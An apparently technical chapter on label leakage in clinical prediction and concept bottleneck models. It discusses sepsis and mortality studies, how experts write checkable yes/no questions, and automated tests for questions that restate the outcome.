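A model can also pick up clinicians' opinions from their actions, without anyone asking for them. Doctors who suspect an infection order blood cultures, and doctors who expect a death may call in the palliative-care team. A model that receives these actions as features can predict well by following the staff's suspicions. This is a form of *label leakage*, in which information about the target (the "label" in the training data) reaches a feature in a way that makes good prediction uninformative. *Do no harm*, by Wiens, Saria and colleagues, gives the example of a model that achieves a high AUROC by learning to associate patterns of end-of-life care with a high risk of death.

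Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, predicted death in hospital for 422,534 admissions using only the diagnosis codes that the hospital assigned to the same stay. A logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976. A code for cardiac arrest multiplied the predicted odds of death by 220, one for brain death by 113 and one for a palliative care encounter by 98, which were among the model's largest coefficients. In two other models, the codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate status were both among the four most important features.

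Coders finalise these codes only after the patient has left the hospital or died, so no doctor could have had them when making a prediction. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 published prediction studies that used the same family of databases. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current stay, 37 used that stay's codes, although the databases' documentation warns against it. CHiLL took its questions from the names of diagnosis codes, but its mortality model avoided this problem because the extractor answered the questions from notes written in the first 48 hours.

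Some features reflect the staff's beliefs without looking suspicious. One of the models gave considerable weight to superficial injury of the cornea, a scratch on the eye. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians take the time to record such minor problems when a patient is stable. If they are right, this feature partly measured how worried the staff were about the patient.

Early information can also leak the outcome. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that many US hospitals use to warn of sepsis. Epic, which makes hospital record software, built the model as a logistic regression that updates each patient's score every 20 minutes. Its features include antibiotics. The researchers applied it to 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They evaluated the model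 three times, changing only which predictions counted.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement (another blood test). In 85% of the stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The second row of the table is therefore not a fair test of prediction, because most of the doctors had already acted, even though the patients had not yet met the criteria. Before the doctors acted, the model did no better than guessing. Patients it flagged at that stage had a 5% chance of sepsis, about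 the same as any patient in the study.

Leakage may not account for the whole drop. Patients also had less data on record at the earlier time, with a median of 22 orders versus 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that Epic's model relied more on what doctors had done. The study covered one hospital, and experts still disagree about how to define sepsis.

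That disagreement affects the target too. Many sepsis models learn to predict when a patient will meet the formal Sepsis-3 definition. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start seven hours before the patient met the definition. A model that predicts two hours ahead that a patient will meet the definition would therefore often alert five hours after clinicians would have started antibiotics.

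This kind of leakage is easy to introduce when a language model answers questions about clinical notes, because the notes are full of doctors' suspicions. The answer to "Does the patient have a fever?" describes the patient. The answer to "Is there concern about infection?" is likely to be the doctor's opinion, and the answer to "Did anyone order blood cultures?" reveals that opinion indirectly.

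The usual advice is a "no time machine" rule, which forbids features from after the moment of prediction. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that this rule is too simple and asks developers to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions, including how often a model runs and who its output is for. The Epic study shows why cadence matters. A model that updates every 20 minutes keeps producing scores long after the doctors have decided, and all of those late scores can obey the rule. The framework also accepts some label leakage as appropriate.

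### The case for keeping the doctor's judgement

The argument for leaving clinicians' judgements in the model is serious. A doctor has seen the patient's color, heard the breathing and talked to the family, and little of this reaches the notes, so removing the doctor's opinion on principle discards evidence that no other question can recover. The embolism studies support this. Van Maanen and colleagues found that the risk of embolism was three times as high when the doctor's opinion was positive, and they judged the opinion's accuracy consistent across subgroups, including patients with none, one, or several of the other Wells items. Klok and colleagues mention earlier work in which a doctor's unstructured judgement improved the accuracy of a different score.

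Questions about a doctor's recorded opinion also avoid part of the objection to questions that restate the outcome. Nobody can check an extractor's own estimate of risk against the chart, but if the question is whether a doctor has written a do-not-resuscitate order, anyone can look for the order and ask the doctor for the reasons. Wording alone can determine which kind a question is. To answer "Is embolism the most likely diagnosis?", the extractor has to make its own judgment, whereas "Does the doctor consider embolism the most likely diagnosis?" only requires it to report the doctor's.

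The drawback is that opinions vary with the people who hold them. In van Maanen and colleagues' 16 studies, the share of patients whose doctors thought embolism most likely ranged from 22% to 62%. A positive opinion multiplied the risk by anywhere from 1.5 to 7.7, depending on the study. A coefficient fitted to the opinions at one hospital may therefore be badly wrong at another. The person who gave the opinion also learns nothing new from it, however accurate it is.

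So the doctor's judgement is legitimate evidence for a reader who doesn't already have it. A hospital that wants the most accurate forecast should include it, but a model that advises the same doctor should leave it out, or at least show its prediction without that judgement. If the judgement is included, the explanation should list it separately, because an overall judgement can reduce the weight the model gives to specific findings.

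### From the user to the list of questions

When choosing questions, the designer therefore has to start by writing down who will read the explanation and what that person already knows, then remove every question whose answer only repeats that person's own opinion or decision.

Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction in advance and checking whether each feature was really available by then. They advise using the time when the record system stored an entry, since other timestamps can be misleading. Even a flag marking a diagnosis as "present on admission" doesn't show that the information was available in time, because coders add the flag afterwards. *From Sentiment to Signal* recommends repeating the analysis without the last 24 and 48 hours of each stay, when notes often mention comfort care or support for the family. Such language follows from a decision already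 made. But cutting those hours may also remove some of the most important clinical changes.

The designer then names the action that the prediction is meant to guide, which can change what the model should predict. For example, doctors deciding who should get intensive care need to know each patient's risk without it. Past patients who received intensive care may have survived because of it, so a model trained on all patients' outcomes would rate similar patients as safe. One remedy, described in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026), is to train only on patients who did not receive the treatment. This works if the features capture whatever influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and if some patients of every kind went without the treatment. Orders that limit treatment cause the opposite problem, because they will have contributed to some of the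 recorded deaths.

Designers who have a language model write the code should state this explicitly. Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic prediction tasks of this kind. On the healthcare task, with no hint in the prompt, the six older models never handled the problem correctly, and the newer models did so in only 2% of their answers. When the prompt described the treatment and the intended use, nearly all of the newer models' answers were correct.

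Once the designer has settled the reader, the moment and the action, they can decide which relations between a question and the outcome are acceptable. The table gives four examples in which the outcome is death in hospital.

| Reader and moment | Purpose | Ask about | Leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward doctor, 48 hours after admission | Choose a treatment | Intermediate states and earlier conditions | Overall risk, and the team's own orders and suspicions |
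| Palliative-care team, every morning | Find patients whom nobody has referred | The same, plus other doctors' recorded expectations | Existing palliative-care referrals |
| Bed manager, every morning | Forecast how many beds will be free | Anything known by that morning, including overall risk | Anything recorded later |
| Research team, after discharge | Learn which patients were vulnerable, and why | Earlier conditions, with intermediate states in a separate model | Overall risk, recorded expectations and consequences of death |

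None of the four should use features that are part of the definition of death or consequences of it, since these only show that the patient has died. Those features are useful for other tasks, such as finding deaths that the hospital failed to record.

If the designer is unsure whether a question is too close to the outcome, they can fit the model with and without it. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* recommends a similar check where local practice helps to define the target. For example, researchers can repeat the analysis with a definition of sepsis that doesn't depend on antibiotics, to see whether the model was only predicting what doctors usually do.

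CHiLL's question "Is the condition life-threatening?" is a doubtful case. In a model of mortality, it has the extractor judge something very close to the risk of death, so a ward doctor's model should drop it, while a bed manager's could keep it. Reworded as "Has a doctor described the condition as life-threatening?", it would become a recorded expectation, which the palliative-care team could use. McInerney and colleagues also used the original question to predict whether patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. Its coefficient was at the bottom of the list, which they thought made medical sense. The question could stay in that model because a threat to life is different from a return to the hospital.

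## Writing the questions with an expert

Once the designer knows who will read the explanation, an expert has to supply the questions. It helps to do this in a fixed order. The team first defines the outcome and asks the expert what they look for before deciding. The team then turns each reply into a question about one property that someone could check in the record. Next, the expert writes down which way the answer to each question should move the prediction, removes questions that restate the outcome, and revises the list after trying it on real records.

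The chest X-ray study by McInerney and colleagues covers most of these steps, and its full list of questions is public, including the doubtful ones. A radiologist on the research team wrote 105 yes/no questions for sorting X-ray reports under 12 labels, such as pneumonia, fracture and edema.

### Defining the outcome

A definition should specify what counts as the outcome, by when it must occur, and which documents the extractor may read. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) did this in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, after general surgery. A patient counted as a case if creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, rose by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours of the operation or reached at least 1.5 times its earlier level within seven days. The extractor read only the anesthesiologist's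 preoperative note. Because the outcome is a later rise in creatinine, a question about high creatinine before surgery does not restate it, as it would if the outcome were "poor kidney function".

Without a clear cut-off in time, a team can find itself predicting something that has already happened. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* describes a comparison of more than 50 language models at identifying cardiac arrests from discharge summaries and other records. The best reached AUROCs of about 0.9, but this was not prediction, because the care team had already established that the arrests had happened.

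The labels in the X-ray study have a similar weakness. They came from CheXpert, a program that marks the findings in a report. CHiLL's extractor read the same reports, which McInerney and colleagues noticed often state the label outright. They say that predicting these labels has no practical use, and that they chose the task to show how an expert can write questions. The task also makes it easy to write questions that restate the label, since a report that mentions cardiomegaly answers a question about an enlarged heart.

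### Asking what the expert looks for

The question "What would you look for before you decided?" is more likely to bring out the findings behind an expert's conclusion than "What predicts this?", which invites a conclusion such as "the patient looks very ill". The radiologist's 14 questions for edema never use the word "edema". They are about findings such as fluid in the fissures between the lobes of the lung, or Kerley B lines, which are short lines near the lung's edge.

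*Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) describes a much slower version of this step, used to predict whether prostate cancer would return within five years of treatment. Oncologists and data scientists met regularly for over a year to read progress notes together. They named the concepts that mattered, then looked for ways to measure each one from the record. For example, they measured tumor volume as the percentage of prostate regions where the biopsy had found cancer and the percentage of each tissue sample that the cancer occupied. The team read only notes from before treatment, so that nobody would choose features with the outcome in mind.

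Published diagnostic criteria are a quicker source. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Hospital Malnutrition Screening* drew on such criteria to write 20 multiple-choice questions and applied them to each patient's longest note from between 24 hours before admission and the first midnight. But if doctors diagnose the condition by the same criteria, each question restates part of the diagnosis.

### One checkable property per question

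Feng and colleagues had a language model draft their questions, and their instructions to it would also suit a human author. A question should not join two properties, such as having an infection or being elderly, because the coefficient could not show which one mattered. It should not ask something that has the same answer for nearly everyone, such as whether a hospital patient is in hospital. The meaning of a "yes" has to be clear, so a question should not ask whether a patient is "experiencing difficulty", which could be physical or financial. A new question should also not duplicate an old one. The instructions rule out any pair whose answers would agree more than 95% of the time, and give homelessness and housing insecurity as an example.

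McInerney and colleagues recommend questions whose answers are easy to check against the record. A practical test is whether two doctors who disagree about an answer could settle it by pointing to a line in the chart.

One question in the kidney project, whether the surgery was high-risk, failed this test at first. The answer is a judgement and also rather close to the outcome. The team worried that clinicians would answer such vague questions differently for the same patient, so they required definitions with examples. The new version mentioned major abdominal surgery and an expected blood loss of more than 500 mL. Most of it can be checked, although it still combines two properties.

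Precise wording did not clearly improve the predictions. The AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73 on patients from the same period but fell from 0.77 to 0.76 on later patients. The team also started asking about medication in the same round, so the wording may not explain these changes. The better reason to word questions precisely is consistency, which Feng and colleagues say improved substantially.

### Writing down the expected direction

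Before anyone fits the model, the expert should note whether a "yes" ought to raise the prediction, lower it or make no clear difference, and why. The radiologist in the X-ray study did part of this by marking, for each question and label, whether a "yes" would probably support the label or was probably irrelevant to it.

The researchers later ranked the questions by coefficient and calculated an agreement score for each label. Like an AUROC, this score is the chance that a randomly chosen supporting question has a larger coefficient than a randomly chosen question from the rest. Random coefficients would score about 0.5. The table shows seven of the labels.

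| Label | Supporting questions | Agreement score | Did a supporting question have the largest coefficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Pneumothorax | 4 | 0.84 | Yes |
| Fracture | 4 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Edema | 14 | 0.62 | No |
| Cardiomegaly | 16 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Support devices | 24 | 0.49 | No |
| Lung opacity | 2 | 0.29 | No |
| Average of all 12 labels | | 0.67 | Yes for 5 of the 12 |

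An average of 0.67 is better than chance but modest, and the highest and lowest scores probably depend more on the list than on the model. Enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widened shadow of the heart and the structures around it, has a perfect score, but its only supporting question is about an "enlarged cardiomediastinal silhouette", which is the label itself. The score therefore only shows that the question closest to the label had the largest coefficient. Without this label, the average falls to 0.64.

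A lung opacity is an area of the lung that looks whiter than normal on an X-ray. The radiologist listed two supporting questions for it, about blood and about fluid in the air sacs, and neither had one of the 20 largest coefficients. But more than 15 other questions are about some kind of opacity, such as a hazy or a rounded one, and the list puts them under other headings. A hazy opacity in the lung is a lung opacity, so a good model would give that question a large coefficient, which would count as disagreement with the radiologist. McInerney and colleagues acknowledge that the original marks were not necessarily complete. The same problem may have lowered the score for support devices, because several feeding tubes appear under "other features".

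The radiologist also had no mark for a "yes" that counts *against* a label. A normal heart outline should lower the prediction of cardiomegaly, but the radiologist could only mark it as irrelevant.

A later review found that apical lucency had a surprising sign in the atelectasis model. The radiologist had listed that question under pneumothorax and judged its sign for atelectasis only after seeing the coefficients. A habit in how radiologists write reports plausibly explains the sign. But an expert who has already seen a coefficient can often think of a reason for it, so writing down the expected sign beforehand is a stricter test.

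When a coefficient contradicts the expert, McInerney and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The extractor may have answered wrongly, the data may contain a correlation that doesn't hold elsewhere, or, less likely in their view, the expert may be mistaken. The expert may also have been thinking about the question on its own, whereas its coefficient depends on the other questions in the model.

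### Finding the questions that repeat a label

McInerney and colleagues dropped the labels consolidation and pleural effusion, which exactly matched two of the questions, but kept several labels that were near matches. They also kept the two matching questions, which the radiologist had listed as signs of pneumonia and edema. The model for each label used all 105 questions, so a question written for one label could also restate another label.

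| Label | Question | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | Does this patient have an enlarged heart? | The same finding in plain English |
| No finding | Is this patient normal? | Nearly the same overall judgement |
| Atelectasis | Is there a collapse of a lung? | Almost the definition, though the radiologist wrote it for pneumothorax |
| Support devices | Does this patient have a pacemaker? | One member of the category |
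| No finding | Does this patient have clear lungs? | One part of the judgement |
| Edema | Does this patient have Kerley B lines? | A separate sign |

McInerney and colleagues give an enlarged heart as an example of a verifiable feature, but in a model that predicts cardiomegaly, this feature restates the label. The designer therefore has to check both that a feature can be verified and that it doesn't restate the label.

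The same list contains better questions for both labels. "Is this patient normal?" could be replaced with questions about specific findings, such as whether the lungs are clear, the heart outline is normal, and the angles where the diaphragm meets the ribs are sharp (fluid blunts them). For cardiomegaly, one question is whether the carina, the fork at the bottom of the windpipe, is splayed. An enlarged left atrium can push the fork apart, so a "yes" suggests which part of the heart has grown.

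The X-ray labels are only names for what a report describes, so someone auditing CheXpert may just want to know that the report mentions an enlarged heart. The near matches are reasonable for that purpose, but one direct question would be enough, without a model of 105 questions.

A question that restates the diagnosis is more harmful when doctors need the model to make a difficult one. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built to identify past cases of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure that hospitals often fail to record. A language model used patients' notes and reports to answer questions about conditions such as pneumonia and heart failure. It also produced an overall assessment of whether the patient had ARDS, which the diagnostic model used as a feature.

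Narain and colleagues argue that answers from the notes are less likely to leak the label, because doctors wrote the notes independently of the labelling. But a clinician labelled the patients by reading their notes, X-ray reports and heart scans, so the labels were not independent of the text.

For one patient without ARDS, the model's prediction was correct until the researchers added the answers extracted from the notes. The extractor had wrongly detected ARDS, which made the prediction wrong. Changing that answer to "no" corrected the prediction. Narain and colleagues present this as evidence that such errors are easy to fix, but a person making this correction must already know whether the patient has ARDS, which is what the model was supposed to predict.

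A question's wording can suggest that it restates the outcome. *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026) includes a prompt for removing interpretation from summaries of patients' records. It deletes phrases such as "increases risk", "reassuring" and "concerning for", and any overall assessment of risk, but keeps diagnoses, lab values, medications and dates. An expert can look for the same phrases in draft questions, but will miss some restatements this way. For example, "Is this patient normal?" contains none of these phrases.

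### Trying the list on real records

While marking 50 X-ray reports by hand, the radiologist noticed many useful features missing from the list. But those reports belonged to the test set, which researchers set aside to evaluate the finished model. An earlier trial on other reports would have left time to add questions about these features. The radiologist could also have used it to find questions about signs that almost never appear.

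A trial can also reveal wrong labels, as it did for the edema report. That case doesn't show how common such errors are, because McInerney and colleagues picked the report after noticing that edema seemed to apply. The prediction was right, but the radiologist thought that the most influential answers, about fluid in the air sacs, more often indicate pneumonia or other causes than edema.

Feng and colleagues built their method, HACHI, around repeated trials. A language model drafts yes/no questions and searches for a small set that predicts well. Clinicians and data scientists then review the questions, the answers for individual patients and the wrong predictions, and change the instructions for the next round. Besides the kidney project, they used HACHI to predict which children arriving in an emergency department with a head injury would be diagnosed with traumatic brain injury. The table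 shows what the two teams changed.

| Project | What the team noticed | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Head injury | "Brain bleed" was a strong predictor, but doctors usually learn of a bleed only from a CT scan | Removed children who already had a diagnosis or scan results |
| Head injury | One question asked whether the note mentioned a coma score, which describes the note and not the child | Required the form "Does the note mention the patient having ...?" |
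| Head injury | A normal coma score *raised* the predicted risk | Accepted a question only if its coefficient had the expected sign |
| Head injury | The model worked much better at one hospital campus than at the other | Gave both campuses equal weight |
| Kidney injury | No question asked about the type of surgery | Asked for surgical factors as well as patient characteristics |
| Kidney injury | Some questions were too vague | Required definitions with examples |

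The brain bleed question best shows why a clinician should be involved. The first model's AUROC was 0.92, which surprised the team. An automatic search would have kept the question, but the clinical team recognised that the answer should not have been available yet. They found that many of the children had come from another emergency department already diagnosed. Removing the affected children reduced the number of cases from 400 to 304, and the AUROC fell only to 0.90.

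The rule about signs is more debatable. It gave the team a list that made clinical sense, with no loss of accuracy, but such a rule also hides evidence. It would have removed apical lucency from the atelectasis model, along with the clue to how radiologists write reports. The expected signs also came from the language model, not the clinicians. It is safer to find out why a sign is wrong before excluding the question.

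Even the final head-injury list broke one of HACHI's own rules. One question asked whether the child had experienced head trauma, and the answer was "yes" for 95% of the children. Among the other 5%, the team found cases where staff suspected an injury but nobody had seen it and there was no reliable history, for example because the child had been abandoned. A "no" therefore meant roughly that nobody knew what had happened. The question's wording doesn't suggest this, and the team learned it only by reading individual answers.

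Each round took the teams about one or two hours of review, and three or four rounds were enough. Feng and colleagues usually changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much each edit helped. Everyone involved worked at the same academic medical center, and another team might have made different choices.

### When a language model writes the first draft

In HACHI, experts corrected the language model's draft. ClinStructor, which predicts death from admission notes, used the model's 50 draft questions unchanged. K and colleagues asked the model for questions whose answers would predict mortality well, and told it to prefer open questions to yes/no ones. They suggest that people could review the final list to reduce bias, but report no edits by clinicians.

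None of the 50 questions asks for the risk of death, so a draft can avoid restating the outcome. But an expert would have plenty to correct. The list asks about both a history of "chronic conditions" and a history of "chronic diseases", and about both "hospitalizations" and "previous hospital admissions", although K and colleagues found no duplicates when they inspected it. One question asks for the current treatment plan, and an answer such as "comfort care only" would reveal that the staff already expected the patient to die. Other questions, such as the one about the patient's physical exam status, are too broad to explain much. For an average patient, 40% to 50% of the answers were "N/A", meaning that the question didn't apply or the note lacked the information.

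Experts can also rate draft questions, but rating how predictive each question seems is not enough. In their earlier work on Bayesian concept bottleneck models, Feng and colleagues predicted which heart failure patients would return to the hospital. Four clinicians rated the questions from 1 to 3 for how predictive they seemed. Questions from the new method averaged 2.5, while those from other methods averaged 2.1 or less. The clinicians liked that some questions pointed to something the hospital could do, such as scheduling follow-up appointments. But the method also often chose "complex medical history", which is hard to verify and suggests no action. Rating predictiveness also cannot identify questions that restate the outcome, since "Is the patient likely to be readmitted?" would deserve a 3. Experts should therefore rate separately whether each question is clear, checkable and distinct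 from the outcome.

The prostate cancer study provides the strongest evidence that experts may be unnecessary, but the cancer returned in only 11 of its 147 patients, too few to rank the three approaches it compared. Wang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.771 for their clinicians' features and 0.761 for those of SNOW, a group of language-model agents that proposed, extracted and checked features without human help. When a language model extracted the features that the clinicians had defined, the AUROC was 0.732. These scores don't show whether a feature was vague or restated the outcome, which are the faults clinicians found in HACHI's drafts.

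### Replacing "Is the patient at risk of death?"

Suppose the reader is a ward doctor who wants to know, 48 hours after admission, why a model predicts that a patient will die in the hospital. The eight questions below could replace the one about the risk of death. Each is limited to what the record contains by hour 48. They are a first draft for a clinician to correct. Seven narrow a topic from ClinStructor's list, such as oxygen saturation or a history of cancer.

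| Question | Expected effect of "yes" | Where to check | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did systolic blood pressure fall below 90 mmHg? | Raises risk | Vital signs chart | Drugs that raise blood pressure can hide shock |
| Did oxygen saturation fall below 90%? | Raises risk | Vital signs chart | Extra oxygen can hide failing lungs, and some lung patients always have low levels |
| Was the patient hard to wake? | Raises risk | Nursing observations | Sedatives have the same effect |
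| Did creatinine reach 1.5 times its earlier level? | Raises risk | Lab results | Requires an earlier result for comparison |
| Did a blood culture grow bacteria? | Raises risk | Lab results | Results can take days, and skin bacteria can contaminate the sample |
| Does the patient have cancer that has spread to another organ? | Raises risk | Scan and pathology reports | May partly reflect a decision to limit treatment |
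| Did the patient need help with washing before admission? | Raises risk | Nursing assessment | Staff often don't record it |
| Did the patient come in for a planned operation? | Lowers risk | Admission record | Surgeons choose patients who are fit enough, so a lower risk doesn't show that surgery protects |

A doctor can check every answer without forming an opinion about whether the patient will survive. The first five questions concern the patient's present state, and their answers could prompt some action. The other three cover how the patient came to the hospital, and help explain why two people with the same blood pressure might have different prospects.

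For the questions about the blood culture and help with washing, "no" could mean a negative answer or that nobody tested or asked. The extractor should be able to answer "not recorded", much as ClinStructor's could answer "N/A", and the model should treat this as a separate answer. Even then, a missing culture can be a clue to what the doctors suspected.

Yes/no questions also discard severity. A systolic pressure of 89 and one of 50 both count as a "yes", although the second is far more dangerous. Where the hospital already stores blood pressure, oxygen saturation and creatinine as numbers, the model should use those numbers directly. The extractor can then be used for information that is mostly in the notes, such as how well the patient was managing at home.

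## Testing whether a question only restates the outcome

A clinician can read twelve questions in a few minutes and cross out any that restate the outcome. CHiLL's X-ray list is harder to check because it has 105 questions, and each could restate any of 12 labels. A language model can draft thousands of questions. Researchers have therefore looked for automated tests. Some compare a question's wording with the name of the outcome. Others examine how the fitted model uses the question, or how much an explanation helps another model predict the answer.

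### Comparing the wording with the outcome

Later work often copies a filter from *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). To get concepts for classifying images, the researchers asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Some answers just named the class. Using "cat" as a concept to explain why an image was classified as a cat would be circular, so they deleted every concept that was too similar to a class name.

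They measured similarity with text encoders. A text encoder turns a phrase into a vector (a list of numbers), and phrases with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

where *u·v* multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products, and ‖*u*‖ is the length of the vector. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Oikarinen and colleagues combined the similarities from two encoders. One was the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and the other was a general sentence encoder. They deleted any concept with a similarity above 0.85 to any class name.

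Their example is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. GPT-3 produced 177 concepts for it, three of which were too long to keep. The similarity filter then removed ten more.

| Deleted concept | Class it was too close to | Does it restate the class? |
|---|---|---|
| a cat, a deer, a horse | cat, deer, horse | Yes |
| a plane | airplane | Yes |
| a car, car, cars | automobile | Yes |
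| vehicle | automobile | No, it is a broader category |
| animal | dog | No, it is a broader category |
| truck driver | truck | No, it is a person |

The filter was right about seven of the ten. Being an animal is a vague reason for calling something a dog, but it rules out the ships and trucks. A truck driver is good evidence of a truck, but is not the same thing as a truck.

The deletions changed the explanations a great deal but barely affected accuracy. In a model with no filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" were for "cars", "car" and "a car". With all the filters on, the largest were for four wheels and a steering wheel. Accuracy was 86.26% with every filter and 86.74% without the class-name filter. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the figures were 71.89% and 71.93%. The researchers chose the 0.85 cut-off by trial and error to get the most useful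 explanations.

Some restatements stayed in the model. For example, "hamper" is one of ImageNet's classes, and one of the model's concepts was "a laundry basket", which means nearly the same thing. That concept was among the five most active for one photo of a hamper, but the model still classified the photo as a shopping basket. Oikarinen and colleagues corrected the error by changing the weights of another active concept, "made of rope or string". Because this concept describes the object's material, they could reason that hampers are more often woven than shopping baskets.

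Recent methods filter concepts in much the same way. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) applies the same two encoders and the same cut-off to medical images. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also deletes concepts with a similarity above 0.85 to a class label. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses a cruder rule, discarding any concept whose text contains a class name.

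Matching text in this way would work badly for clinical questions. If the outcome is "death", the rule deletes "Does the patient have a family history of sudden death?" and keeps "Is the patient unlikely to survive this stay?" It also fails to match "cardiomegaly" with "an enlarged heart". Text encoders should handle synonyms better, but the 0.85 cut-off suits short phrases such as "four wheels". Clinical questions are whole sentences, and many open with "Does this patient have", which could make unrelated questions score as similar. It is better to compare only the property in each question with several names for the outcome, and to review questions with high similarity instead of deleting them automatically.

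Many methods also choose concepts in ways that favor the ones a wording filter is meant to remove. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) keeps only concepts that appear often enough in the texts and that separate the classes. The second criterion favors concepts that restate the class, because they separate the classes best. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) scores a list of concepts by whether each image strongly activates a few of them or weakly activates many. This helps find irrelevant concepts, but a concept that names the class would probably score very well.

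The method in *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from thousands of unnamed patterns inside a neural network. In each round, it adds a pattern that helps to close the gap between a small readable model and an accurate black-box model. It names the chosen patterns only at the end, so a filter that checks wording can't be used during selection. Stammer and colleagues argue that a strong correlation with the label doesn't by itself make a concept a shortcut, because a coarse concept is enough if a coarse property separates the classes. That is a good reason not to delete concepts just because they predict well, but it doesn't help to distinguish a coarse cause from a restatement of the outcome. They recommend that a person check the names, which is practical for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

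### Keeping the class names on purpose

Some researchers keep restatements on purpose. Cui, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CEIR*, built a system that sorts photos into groups without labels. They reused most of the filters from the label-free model but kept concepts related to the classes, and tagged them with the class name. They did this because the system has no correct answers to learn from, and they expected class-related concepts to give it a better description of each photo.

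They also tested what happened without those concepts. The table shows the percentage of photos that ended up in the right group.

| Photo collection | Largest encoder, with | Largest encoder, without | Smallest encoder, with | Smallest encoder, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.70 | 95.28 | 69.19 | 67.96 |
| CIFAR-100, in 20 groups | 62.53 | 63.64 | 45.09 | 42.54 |
| STL-10 | 99.19 | 98.83 | 95.23 | 94.68 |

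The losses are small, and in one case the result improved. Cui and colleagues conclude that worries about label leakage may be unfounded, which seems fair for the quality of the grouping. But accuracy would also change little if the remaining concepts carried the same information as the class names, as wheels and wings probably do for cars and planes. The comparison can't show whether the class names made the explanations worse, because it only measures the grouping.

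One of CEIR's intended uses is to label new photos automatically, and "airplane" is the right concept for that. *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) also includes each class's name among its concepts, and uses them to pick a small, useful subset of the training data. Neither use requires anyone to read the concepts as reasons, whereas a mortality model's list of questions exists so that somebody can read it.

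### Watching the question in the fitted model

A question that restates the outcome in unusual wording can still stand out by how well it predicts. One check is to fit a model to each question alone and compare its AUROC with that of the full list. Another is to drop one question at a time and refit. The two checks behave differently on the 1,000 made-up patients from the earlier example, some in shock and some with cancer. The full list has three questions, one of which gives each patient's exact risk of death.

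| Questions in the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Risk of death, shock and cancer | 0.773 |
| Without the risk of death | 0.773 |
| Without shock | 0.773 |
| Without cancer | 0.773 |
| Risk of death alone | 0.773 |
| Shock alone | 0.699 |
| Cancer alone | 0.675 |

Fitting a model to each question alone identifies the restatement, since only the risk question predicts as well as the full list. Dropping one question at a time doesn't identify it, because the risk answer compensates for the loss of either condition, and the two conditions together compensate for the loss of the risk answer. A designer who wanted a shorter list could even drop shock and then cancer, see no change either time, and be left with only the restatement.

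The refitted coefficients reveal more than the AUROC. When the risk question is removed from the model, the coefficients of shock and cancer rise from 0.24 to 1.79. A rise like that means the removed question had accounted for part of their association with the outcome. It doesn't show that the question only restated the outcome, because removing a question about an intermediate state has the same effect. In the earlier example, where a blood infection did all its harm through shock, removing the shock question would raise the infection's coefficient from zero to 1.13, even though shock is a valid finding.

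McInerney and colleagues ran a version of the removal test on their X-ray models. After fitting, they removed questions in order of their average coefficient across all the labels, smallest first, and measured the AUROC. With graded answers, performance declined gradually, which they took as a sign that many questions were contributing. That is reassuring about the list as a whole, but a question that restates one label could dominate the model for that label and hardly affect the average.

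A restatement can also look harmless because the extractor answers it badly. When Flan-T5 predicted the label "no finding" directly, its AUROC was 0.23, which someone looking for high values would overlook. But an AUROC of 0.23 is as informative as one of 0.77, because a model can reverse the order with a negative coefficient. Fitting a model to each question, instead of only scoring the raw answers, would reveal such a restatement. It wouldn't reveal one whose answers are close to random, which would look like a weak question and do little damage until someone used a better extractor.

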